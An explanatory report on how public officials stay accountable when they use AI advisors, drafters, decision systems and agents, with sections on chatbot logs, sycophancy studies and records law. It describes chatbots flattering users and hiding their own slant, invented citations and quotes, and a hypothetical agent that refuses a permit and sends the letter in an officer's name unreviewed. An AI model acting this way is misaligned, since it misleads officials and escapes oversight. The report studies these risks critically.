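# Accountability when public officials rely on AI advisors and agents

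## How officials answer for their decisions, and where AI enters

Public officials issue licences, assess taxes, pay or refuse benefits and draft laws. Because the public gives them these powers, they have to answer for what they do. A growing number now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. They ask a chatbot for advice, have it draft letters and regulations, run software that decides cases without them, or let an AI system send messages and change files in their name. The rules that keep officials answerable, such as duties to keep records, explain decisions and give auditors access, were mostly written when officials who wanted help asked other people. How well those rules work when officials use AI depends on what accountability requires.

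### What accountability consists of

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the usage in speeches and policy papers, where the word often means little more than good government. The actor, a single official or a whole agency, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a court, an audit office or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

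Under this definition, an official who is free to keep silent is not accountable, even if she often chooses to talk. Publishing its files does not by itself make an agency accountable, because publication does not ensure that any particular body will examine them. Bovens treats freedom of information as a precondition for accountability that gives forums material to work with. The definition excludes consulting residents before a decision, because accountability concerns past conduct. It also excludes simple orders from superiors, which direct an official without requiring her to justify anything.

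Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some require only reporting and debate. Bovens would include them, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being answerable from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" to "sanctions" because some bodies, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish but still get people redress. The consequence can be a fine, a resignation or bad press, and the body that imposes it may not be the one that asked the questions.

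Bovens points out that officials who expect hostile questions often adjust their policy in advance. A forum that can no longer question officials effectively therefore also loses its influence on decisions it would never have examined.

### One refused permit

Take an invented case of an ordinary kind. A café owner applies to the city for a permit to put tables on the pavement. An officer in the permit office refuses, and her letter says that the tables would leave too little room for wheelchairs. The law on who may look into such a refusal differs from place to place, but in most democracies these forums can reach it in some form:

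| Forum | What it wants to know | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Records requester (the owner, a neighbour, a journalist) | What is in the file? | Publicity, or evidence for a complaint elsewhere |
| Superior | Why did you refuse, and did you follow the office's rules? | A corrected decision, a reprimand |
| Auditor | Does the office treat similar cafés alike, and at what cost? | A critical report, which others have to enforce |
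| Court | Did the law allow this official to refuse on this ground? | An order to cancel the refusal or decide again |
| City council | Why does the office turn down so many cafés? | New rules, a smaller budget, pressure on the head of the office |
| Voters | Has the council run the city well? | Defeat at the next election |

Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and judge by different standards. A court may find the refusal lawful while the council thinks it foolish, and the auditor may care mainly that it took four months. Some of the forums also depend on one another. Voters hand power to the council, which hands it to the head of the permit office, who hands it to the officer. Explanations go back up the same chain, so everyone in the middle questions the person below and answers to the person above. If the officer cannot say why she refused,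 the head of the office cannot explain the refusal to the council.

All these forums need evidence, and the most basic kind is a record of the case: the application, the officer's measurement of the pavement, the emails and the letter. Someone making a records request depends on it entirely. An auditor who wants to compare this café with fifty others needs the office to have kept the same information about each.

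Someone must also have made the decision, and the forum must be able to find out who. This can be hard in large organisations, where many officials work on the same decision and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A court can avoid it by treating the city as a single actor, although it may still need to know whether the person who decided had the legal power to do so. A council can question the head of the office, who takes the blame in public and deals with the staff in private. Bovens finds it fairest to hold each official to account for her own contribution, but this requires the most detailed knowledge of what each person did.

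Accountability also depends on reasons. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the actor's first step as meeting "a reason-giving requirement". The café owner can do little with a bare "no", but can contest "too little room for wheelchairs" by measuring the space. This works only if the letter gives the officer's real reason for refusing. Otherwise the owner and the court spend their effort on a reason that didn't decide the case.

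Last, there has to be a person or institution that can face consequences, such as an officer who can lose their job, a council member who can lose their seat, or a city that can be made to pay damages.

### AI in public offices

The chatbots that officials use run on language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. The model computes how probable each possible next piece is, based on the text so far and on patterns learned from vast amounts of writing, then picks one and repeats. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the output reproduces the style and structure of the training text. A false sentence can therefore be as fluent as a true one. In the permit office, that could mean a well-written refusal that cites a clause that isn't in the city code.

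The share of US public-sector employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 17% in the second quarter of 2023 to 43% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Gallup polling reported by Makridis in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. About half of those users, or 21% of all public-sector employees, used it daily or several times a week. Public-sector use has probably grown since then. It was almost level with private-sector use in late 2025, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put use among all US employees at 53% in August 2026.

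New Zealand's Public Service Commission found less use in its 2025 census of public servants, where 33% had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a much higher figure, based on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The choice of countries may explain part of the gap. Gallup's figures are the safer guide for the United States because Gallup draws its respondents at random. Use also varies considerably within one government. The UK's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) measured time saved rather than use. Among the main departments, the share of staff who said AI saved them an hour or more a week ranged from 22% at the tax authority to 57% at the science and technology department.

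Such surveys count users but give little idea of how they use AI. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed civil servants and studied cases across Europe. They found staff using AI to draft, summarise, code and analyse, often with commercial tools they had picked up on their own. Staff switched between official and outside tools according to convenience, a habit known as "shadow AI". Guidance has lagged behind. In a Gallup poll, only 37% of US public-sector employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

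### Advisor, drafter, decision system, agent

How an AI system affects accountability depends largely on its role in the decision. When it advises or drafts, an official still makes the decision, and the main risk is to the record of how it was made and the reasons for it. When a system decides or acts by itself, the body reviewing the decision may also have no decision-maker to question.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that sorting systems by role groups together systems that raise different problems. A system that "suggests", for example, may return a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. They instead sort systems by how they are built, from hand-coded rules to general-purpose models and agents. Role is the better starting point for working out who must answer for a decision, but how a system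 is built matters a great deal once software decides cases.

Suppose the permit officer uses AI as an advisor. She gives a chatbot the café's measurements and asks whether the city code allows a refusal. The reply is yes, with a legal ground, and she writes the letter herself. The city still has a named person who made the decision and can be disciplined for it. The trace of the decision is weaker, because her question (the prompt) and the reply (the output) may sit in a private account that the permit office does not control. Asking a colleague in the corridor leaves no record either, but the head of the office can ask the colleague what he said and why. With a chatbot, the stored conversation, or chat log, is usually the best evidence available, and journalists and researchers have begun to request and study such logs. The officer's reasons are also weaker if she never checked the ground.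 She can repeat it to a court, and may sincerely believe it, but she cannot explain it further.

When an officer uses a chatbot for drafting, she decides first and the chatbot then writes the letter. She types "refuse, pavement too narrow" and gets back a page that also mentions noise, fire access and the character of the street. If she signs it unchanged, the letter gives grounds that played no part in her decision, and the owner may pay for a sound survey to rebut one of them. Her signature still shows who decided, but the file is complete only if the office also keeps the prompt, which may be the only record of her own reasons. Officials can also draft rules this way. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that the council in Kingsland, Georgia, passed a data centre ordinance that ChatGPT had mostly written.

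An automated decision system decides individual cases without an officer. The owner fills in a web form, the software compares the width of the pavement with a threshold, and a refusal arrives within seconds. Rystrøm and colleagues credit hand-coded systems with better traceability and more uniform procedure, but note that they also diffuse accountability. It is harder to say who decided when one person set the threshold, another coded it, a company sold the software and a manager bought it. Scholars ask, as Rystrøm and colleagues put it, whether the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it should answer for the decision. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and here some of the people involved work outside government, where the council and the voters have little control over them. A court can still proceed against the city, but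 it is harder to find an individual who deserves a sanction. Some philosophers argue that such systems create a "responsibility gap", in which no person can fairly be blamed for a harm.

Whether the owner gets usable reasons depends on how the system was built. If a programmer wrote the rule, the city can state it, for example that tables are refused if they leave less than two metres clear. If the system learned from past refusals, its output may be a score that doesn't correspond to any reason the owner could dispute. Even a readable rule can have effects that aren't apparent from reading it. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a benefits rule that turns away anyone who has been out of work for more than six months in a row, which looks neutral but may discriminate against women who took maternity leave. A court with one refusal letter in front of it could easily miss such an effect,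 while an auditor with the outcomes of a thousand applications would have a better chance of finding it.

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, with little or no approval of each one. The officer might tell it to clear the backlog of pavement applications. The agent opens the café's file, looks up the street on the city map and emails the owner for a missing plan. It waits three days, a deadline that nobody in the office chose, then writes a refusal, sends it under the officer's name and closes the case. All of the forums' needs are now in doubt. A log, if the city arranged for one, may list what the agent did but may not show why it refused the application. The officer whose name is on the letter has not read it and has no reasons of her own to offer. Giving the agent its instruction was still conduct, so on Bovens's definition her superior can ask her to justify it and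 discipline her if she cannot. That would not tell the owner why the café cannot have its tables.

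## Advice from a chatbot compared with advice from a person

People who advise governments must follow many laws and customs, most of which depend on the advisor being able to swear an oath, own shares or lose a job.

### What officials ask chatbots

The most direct evidence of what officials ask chatbots comes from *GovChat*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Through public records requests, the researchers obtained 3,216 conversations from 2023 to 2026 from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. They also catalogued chatbot deployments by 53 federal agencies, 50 states and 77 local governments, so the logs cover a small part of the use they knew about.

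Policy analysis accounted for 651 threads (20.2%), contracting for 508 (15.8%) and public outreach for 319 (about 10%). Officials also used the chatbots for ordinary office work, such as drafting emails. Nineteen percent of the legal citations the chatbots generated were wrong, and some outputs misstated the law.

The researchers also found officials delegating value-laden judgements, which depend on what matters more rather than on what is true. In the permit office, anyone can look up the minimum width of a pavement, but whether a café that is losing money deserves an exception is a value judgement that residents elect a council and pay an officer to make. A careful reader can catch a false citation by searching for the case but can't check a value judgement that way, so a superior who reads the finished memo may never notice that the officer left it to a chatbot.

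Released chatbot logs may not be representative, because some governments refuse to release theirs. In Pennsylvania, the governor's office rejected requests for ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies, and a ruling by the state's open records agency will probably keep many such logs closed, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026). People outside government can't tell whether the withheld conversations look better or worse than the released ones. Records requests will also probably miss much of what staff type into private accounts.

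A log records the advice an official received but not what the official did with it. The 19% error rate is for citations in chatbot outputs, and some officials will have caught the errors before signing anything. The rate also has no human baseline for comparison. It covers three years in which models improved a great deal, so it probably overstates the error rate of current models.

### A prime minister's second opinion

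The best-known case at the top of a government is that of Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who disclosed his use of AI himself. He told the newspaper Dagens Industri, in an interview published on August 3, 2025, that he often turned to AI tools for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes the kind of question he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Kristersson named ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and said his colleagues also used AI in their daily work.

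Critics answered that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on false information and that sensitive state information might end up in an American company's training data. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, replied that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbot and that it served "more as a sounding board".

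That reply addresses secrecy but not the democratic objection. Taken literally, the objection is weak, since nobody elects a prime minister's human advisors either, and voters can still remove a leader who hears a second opinion and then decides. The objection is stronger if it is about how little the public can learn about the advisor. Journalists can find out who a prime minister's human advisors are, where they worked before and what they have argued in public, but they can find out much less about why a chatbot gave him a particular answer.

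An example of the worry about accuracy came later that month, when Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, apologised for a speech in which she used a quotation that ChatGPT had made up (OECD, *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology*, 2025). Kristersson is still in office. His coalition lost its majority in September 2026, but lawmakers confirmed him for a second term on November 30 (Cole, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, 2026).

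### Which rules can reach a chatbot

A court or legislative committee can often summon a minister's advisor and question her under oath about what she told the minister. The advisor remembers the conversation and risks prosecution if she lies. A chatbot has no memory of the conversation and cannot be prosecuted. An investigator could enter the official's question again, but the model would generate a new reply, partly by chance, and the supplier might have replaced the model since then. Any explanation the chatbot gave of its original reply would also be new text. The supplier's engineers can testify about how they trained the model and what instructions they gave it, but usually not about why it produced a particular sentence. The court or committee can still require the official to say what she asked the chatbot and what she did next.

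**Open and balanced advice.** In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs outside groups that advise the federal executive. Congress valued such groups for "expert advice, ideas, and diverse opinions", according to the statute's text on govinfo. Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), a committee may not meet until the agency has filed a charter stating the committee's purpose, its cost and who receives its recommendations. A federal officer attends each meeting. The agency must consider which points of view a fairly balanced membership needs, and most committees expire after two years unless renewed. A federal court, in *EPIC v. Nat'l Sec. Comm'n on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), contrasted the Act's duties with freedom of information law. A records request covers documents an agency already holds, while the Act requires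 certain committees to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without being asked.

None of this applies to an official who consults a chatbot. The Act covers a committee "or other similar group", and the rules define a member as an individual who serves by appointment or invitation. Courts look for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, according to a legal reference chapter on the *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. The rules also exclude meetings where an official seeks individual advice, so asking a chatbot is like telephoning one professor. They exclude groups that advise state or local officials too, so the Act would not apply to any conversation in the *GovChat* collection even if a chatbot counted as a group. The Act might matter if a federal advisory committee used a chatbot for its own work, because the prompts could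 then be among the committee's records.

The exception for individual advice makes sense when an official calls a professor, because the next official will probably call a different one. It fits less well when thousands of officials ask the same model. Each conversation is individual advice, but together they give one source a reach that few committees have had, without a charter or balanced membership. An agency could restore some balance by having staff ask models from different suppliers about important questions.

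The reference chapter on the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* notes that the Act sets no conflict-of-interest rules for committee members, but a section of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial stake. A chatbot has no finances, but its supplier does, and the section does not cover a company merely because officials use its software. For example, the city manager of Kingsland had ChatGPT draft the rules for data centres, and OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT, depends on data centres. That is no evidence that the draft favoured the industry. But a city can require a human consultant with the same stake to declare it, whereas with a chatbot it would have to put that duty into the supplier's contract.

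A lawyer who advises a city owes it competence and confidentiality, and can lose her licence. No licensing body can discipline a chatbot, although a city attorney who copies a false citation from one is still responsible for it. A brief on emerging technology from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026) describes a ruling that attorney-client privilege did not cover a man's conversations with the chatbot Claude, because he had used it on his own rather than at his lawyer's request. Such rulings could help accountability, because a court may find it easier to obtain a legal question an official put to a chatbot than the same question put to the city attorney.

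A human advisor who expects to lose her job over bad advice has a reason to be careful. An agency can stop using a chatbot, but the prospect of cancellation doesn't change the model's next answer. It may influence the supplier, more so the more the contract is worth. Min reports that in August 2025 OpenAI offered the whole US federal workforce its business version of ChatGPT for $1 for the next year. An agency that cancelled would therefore have threatened the company's reputation and later sales more than its current income.

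An advisor who thinks a plan is unlawful can say so in writing, refuse to help or resign, and other people take notice because these steps can hurt her career. A chatbot can produce a warning or a refusal, but the official can rephrase the request or start a new conversation, and no one else has to know. Whether a warning appears depends on how the supplier built the system.

### Influence the official cannot see

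AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that even an accurate summary influences its reader through what it includes and leaves out. An official who works with a human advisor learns over the years what that person tends to stress or ignore. But a supplier can change a chatbot's tendencies overnight by training the model further or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see.

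One experiment shows how much those instructions matter. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran two versions of a chatbot that differed only in the system prompt. The ordinary version already tended to side with its user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. The other version was also instructed to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning, and the gap grew to 59 points. Users did not see the instruction, but they rated the more flattering version somewhat less useful.

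Suppliers also differ in how they train their models to treat a user's opinion. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models responded to users' opinions on 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy. The researchers first made each model choose a side, which they treated as its position. Then, in new conversations, they asked for help with each question twice, once as a user who leaned towards the model's side and once as a user who leaned the other way. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had chosen.

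If *a* is the score when the user agrees with the model and *b* the score when the user disagrees, then

- the influence of the model's own position is (*a* + *b*) / 2
- the influence of the user's position is (*a* − *b*) / 2

A model that always argues for the user's view scores +4 and −4, which gives 0 for the model's own influence and 4 for the user's. A model that argues for its own side whatever the user thinks scores +4 both times, which gives 4 for its own influence and 0 for the user's.

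On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's view, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. An official who switches chatbots may therefore get a different kind of advice without knowing it.

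The models rarely disclosed their position. When users asked about a question in the abstract, replies across all subjects criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had chosen the other side, and 16% if it had chosen the same one. Of the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view. Pradhan and colleagues could also tell which side Ministral favoured from its internal activity, with 88% accuracy, on policy questions where its replies followed the user almost perfectly. By altering that activity, they reversed the advice of two of the three models whose inner workings they could access. Anyone who controls a model could in principle do the same, and the official would see only fluent advice.

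The models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy. This matters for the *GovChat* logs because some of the value-laden judgements in them may be closer to moral dilemmas than to textbook policy questions. The experiment was limited in that language models did all the scoring, each type of request had a single English wording, and every simulated user had an opinion. It also measured only what models write and did not test whether people are swayed by it.

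### Whether the advice changes people's judgement

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. If it does, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Each of the 1,510 US adults in the study worked through ten of thirty decision problems, ranging from tax calculations to sharing money with a stranger. For each problem, they first said which way they were leaning. They then decided some problems alone and others after talking with one of the two chatbots for up to four minutes.

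The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest amount relative to the variation in people's answers. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it compared with having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people's views further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn something from the arguments. On problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

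This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot's agreeableness will harden every opinion. It is weaker evidence about policy, because only a few of the thirty problems resemble a government's choices. In one of them, people rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models built to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did. Pradhan and colleagues describe similarly mixed results. In some studies, advice moved people's judgement even when they knew a bot had written it, while in another an ordinary conversation had an effect too small to detect. Warning people that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence.

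None of these participants was recruited as a public official. Officials often know more about the subject than the people in such experiments, which should make them harder to sway, but they may also consult the same assistant every day for years. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did.

Convergence can also be a problem. When people's answers to a tax calculation move closer together, they are probably approaching the right answer. But there may be no right answer to how much inflation a country should accept for higher incomes, and officials in fifty cities who ask the same model may drift towards whatever position its supplier trained into it. This makes a supplier's slant a more serious risk than sycophancy, which pulls officials in different directions and which colleagues who disagree can expose.

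### The case for asking a chatbot

Human advisors also flatter, and some have interests they don't disclose. Many officials also have few people to ask. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares the reasoning of language models with the official justifications for Romanian bills, starts from the premise that legislators have limited time for a growing number of proposals. A small-town manager without a policy staff is in a similar position. A chatbot can tell her within a minute what objections a neighbouring town faced when it tried the same rule.

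A chatbot can also argue against an official's view on request. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the six models to argue for a named side, all of them did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had chosen themselves. Kristersson's question about thinking "the complete opposite" is therefore a sensible way to use a chatbot. An official gets more from one by asking for the best case against her plan than by describing the plan and asking for an opinion. Unlike a chatbot, a junior employee has a career to protect and may hesitate to make that case to her superior.

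The other advantage of consulting a chatbot is that it leaves a written record. Transformer reports that Kingsland's logs include the city manager's request to "reword this [email] without sound like we broke the law". A spoken request would have survived only in two people's memories. Chat logs also capture early drafts and abandoned ideas, which official files often omit.

A forum can learn more about the official than about the advisor from such a log, because it usually leaves out the system prompt and how the supplier trained the model. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know the prompts, data and programming behind an output, just as it is entitled to know which people help to shape policy. Agencies can keep the prompts themselves, but the supplier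 holds the rest. An agency that wants auditors to see it would do best to secure access in the contract, before anyone has a reason to refuse.

Even the simpler half of the trace is useful only to a forum that can obtain it. The magazine New Scientist managed to publish questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. In the United States, two senior House Democrats were pressing in autumn 2026 for records of President Trump's use of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*).

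## Whether prompts and answers must be kept and released

A chat log helps a court, an auditor or a journalist only if it still exists and they have a right to see it. Record-keeping law determines what an agency must keep and for how long. Freedom of information law, which most US states call public records law, determines what the agency must hand over to someone who asks.

The duty to keep a record is separate from the duty to release it. An agency may have to keep its lawyer's advice for decades without ever having to release it. It may also have to release a rough note that it was free to throw away, if it still had the note when the request arrived. For chat logs, the duty to keep matters more, because a requester can appeal against a refusal, but an appeal cannot recover a conversation that an official has deleted.

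### What US federal agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires federal agencies to "make and preserve" records that adequately document their decisions, policies and essential transactions. On August 21, 2026, William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, whether a prompt or an output is a federal record depends on what the official and the agency then do with it, and using an AI platform does not by itself create one.

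For information to be a record under the Act, an agency must have made or received it in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because the information itself has value. The National Archives applies each of these terms to AI.

An agency has *made* something when an employee or contractor creates or records it in the course of official duties. A prompt typed for work seems to fit that definition easily.

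*Received* means that agency staff accepted or collected the information in the course of their duties, and many outputs do not meet this definition. According to the National Archives, an agency has not necessarily received AI-generated text that a supplier's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, "passively retained". It has received the text if someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. An answer that an official reads on the screen and acts on before closing the tab may therefore not count as received.

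*Preserved* means filed, stored or kept in some other systematic way. The National Archives gives the example of staff who use AI to search for documents when answering freedom of information requests. Their agency may decide that they must save the prompts in each case file, because the agency might later have to describe the search in a formal declaration.

*Appropriate for preservation* extends the definition to material that an agency should keep even though none of its policies mentions it. If the agency determines that it needs the material for legal or business reasons, it should treat the material as a record. The term matters a great deal, and the agency itself decides what meets it.

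The National Archives then lists the circumstances that count. They are whether the agency

- used the information in official business
- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it to others
- integrated it into its systems
- controlled it
- has to keep it for some other business or legal reason.

It does not weight these factors or specify how many must be present. Its examples are narrower than the list. In the example for prompts, they are likely to be records if someone has saved them in an agency system and also circulated them or used them for more than personal convenience. Suppose an official asks ChatGPT which of two bidders to choose, follows the answer and saves nothing. Relying on the answer in a decision counts towards its being a record, but her prompt does not fit the example because it never reached an agency system.

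The status of a log can also change over time. The National Archives describes an employee who turns on a chatbot's history while researching a white paper, then changes her topic and never uses the results. Her log is probably not a record. In its other scenario, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. Keeping that log does not make it a record, but part of it becomes one when the security department copies an employee's history to investigate him. This protects evidence once someone is suspicious, but an auditor who first has reason to look a year later may find that the agency has lawfully cleared the log.

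An official's prompts to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers can be federal records, even when the agency does not have to keep the chatbot itself. The National Archives treats software as a record only if the agency created it, paid a contractor to create it or significantly modified a commercial product. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* describes the use of commercial programs such as ChatGPT as probably outside the Act, but the exclusion covers only the programs.

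Even an exchange that qualifies as a record may be destroyed soon. Agencies may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, and two existing categories fit chat logs well. A *transitory* record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy it as soon as it is no longer needed. An *intermediary* record is one that staff use to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists. If an official uses twelve prompts to produce a report, the agency can destroy the prompts the day she finishes it, though it may have to keep the report for years under the ordinary rules for reports.

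### Whether the federal test is too narrow

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Chris Marcum (2026) reads the memorandum as covering prompts only if agencies maintain them on their own systems, and notes that the public seems to have had no chance to comment on it.

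Marcum's reading is a little stricter than the text, since reliance in a decision is a separate factor and "appropriate for preservation" does not depend on where the material is stored. But an agency that wanted to keep few logs could easily adopt it. Officials would then decide whether a record exists by choosing whether to save the material, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason not to save it.

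There is a reasonable case for the National Archives' approach. Congress wrote a two-part definition, and an archivist cannot ignore either part. Agencies have long treated uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts as non-records, so an official who thinks through a problem with a chatbot has the same freedom as one who uses a notepad. Storing every exchange would be cheap, but someone would have to search and review them when a request came in, and millions of trivial exchanges would make the important ones harder to find. The approach also treats AI like other tools, so an email drafted with AI falls under the rules for emails.

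The disagreement is about whether a chatbot's answer is more like a note to oneself or a letter from an advisor. For exchanges that influence a decision, the letter is the better comparison. An official who is honest and has a good memory can repeat the thoughts in her own note to a superior, but she may not be able to reconstruct a chatbot's claims and arguments, which come from outside the agency. If a consultant had written to her recommending one bidder, the agency would have received the letter when it arrived, whether or not she filed it.

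The Act also requires agencies to *make* adequate records as well as keep those they have, which gives critics a stronger argument than the definition does. The National Archives reminds agencies that their policies must document substantive decisions reached orally and allow proper scrutiny by Congress. If an agency has to write down the substance of a decision made over the telephone, it is hard to see why it should record less about a decision made with a chatbot. The memorandum recommends that agencies adopt formal AI policies but leaves the content to them. An agency could close most of the gap by requiring staff to save any exchange they rely on in a decision.

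### Britain and North Carolina

Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to recorded information that a public authority holds. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that if staff use AI for work, the Act covers both the prompts and the output. If the tool stores past conversations, they are recorded information, and an authority that receives a request for them must search the tool, even if nobody has downloaded them.

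The ICO also rejects inaccuracy as a ground for withholding information. If an authority doubts the accuracy of an AI-generated document and no exemption applies, it should release the document and explain its doubts. Those holding an official to account often need to see the wrong answer that the official believed.

The British approach is weaker at ensuring that prompts and answers are kept. The right to information covers only what an authority holds, so it doesn't help if the authority has already deleted the record, and chatbots often let users delete conversations themselves. The ICO says authorities should move official material from the tool to their own information management system and set retention periods there. An authority that doesn't do this may have few records left to search when it receives a request.

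North Carolina's law defines a public record as material "made or received" in connection with the transaction of public business, which is almost the same wording as the first half of the US federal definition. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (Coates' Canons, University of North Carolina School of Government, 2026) concludes that an official makes a prompt and receives an output, so both are public records. The National Archives reads "received" more narrowly, and the federal Act also has a preservation requirement that the state's definition lacks.

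In North Carolina too, storing records on a supplier's servers is less of an obstacle to their release, because of a case that did not involve AI. The city of Charlotte had hired Ernst & Young to survey its council members. When journalists asked for the answers, the city argued that they were not public records, because they existed only on the firm's servers and council members had received only a link. The state's Court of Appeals rejected this argument in 2023, in *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte*, warning that it would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work". The city had constructive possession, a legal right to obtain something one does not physically have, because its contract obliged the firm to supply the data on request.

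The School of Government thinks the same reasoning arguably applies to chat logs, as long as the official has a right to retrieve them, but expects the state's courts to spend years working out the limits. A contract can settle in advance whether an agency has access to its records. FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) reported that when the US Department of Homeland Security agreed terms with OpenAI, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether the agency could search records stored by the company. Charlotte's contract with Ernst & Young contained the kind of clause that answers this question.

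North Carolina also allows agencies to destroy some logs early. Its retention schedules let them discard many drafts and working papers after approving the final version, but only if the papers "are no longer necessary to support the analysis or conclusions of the official record". This condition is stricter than the federal rule for intermediary records. The School of Government gives the example of a manager who uses a chatbot to choose between qualified job candidates. The conversation is part of how the manager decided, so the agency may have to keep it as a personnel record. Other states also look at content. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* tells agencies to ask what an interaction was about and what it was for.

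Meeting software can create a record of a conversation that would otherwise have left none. If a county manager and a department head discuss a sensitive budget matter over video and one of them turns on automatic transcription, North Carolina's law may require the county to release the transcript. The transcript may also be wrong. The School of Government cites a University of Michigan researcher who found invented text in eight out of ten AI transcripts of public meetings he inspected. The National Archives would treat an AI summary as a likely record if staff circulate it or use it as the official account, but not if one participant keeps it as a reminder.

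### One conversation under three laws

Suppose a contracts manager uses her personal ChatGPT account to describe a cleaning company's late work and ask whether her agency should cancel its contract. Four of the answer's six paragraphs support cancellation, one covers the risk that the agency's own late payments might give the company a claim, and one lists questions for a lawyer. She pastes two of the supporting paragraphs into a memo, and her director cancels the contract.

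| | US federal agency | UK public authority | North Carolina agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pasted paragraphs | A record, as part of the memo | Covered, as part of the memo | A public record, as part of the memo |
| Her question | She made it, but the agency may decide it is not a record | Covered while the account stores it | A public record |
| The rest of the answer | Perhaps never "received" | Covered while the account stores it | A public record |
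| When she may delete the chat | At once if it is not a record; if it is an intermediary one, when the memo exists | When the authority's retention rules allow, but not to defeat a request | After final approval, if the memo's conclusions no longer need it for support |

The important part of the conversation is the warning she left out. At the federal agency, the company might obtain the memo and never learn that its author had read about the late payments. The agency would have good reason to keep the whole exchange anyway, because a cancelled contract can easily end in court, and material an agency needs for its legal obligations is appropriate for preservation. But someone at the agency would have to know the exchange existed and decide to keep it before she cleared her history.

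Her use of a personal account makes this less likely. Federal law requires employees who do official business on a private messaging account to copy or forward their messages to an official one within 20 days. But the law defines electronic messages as communications between individuals, so it probably does not cover a conversation with a chatbot. The memorandum has no separate rule for personal accounts.

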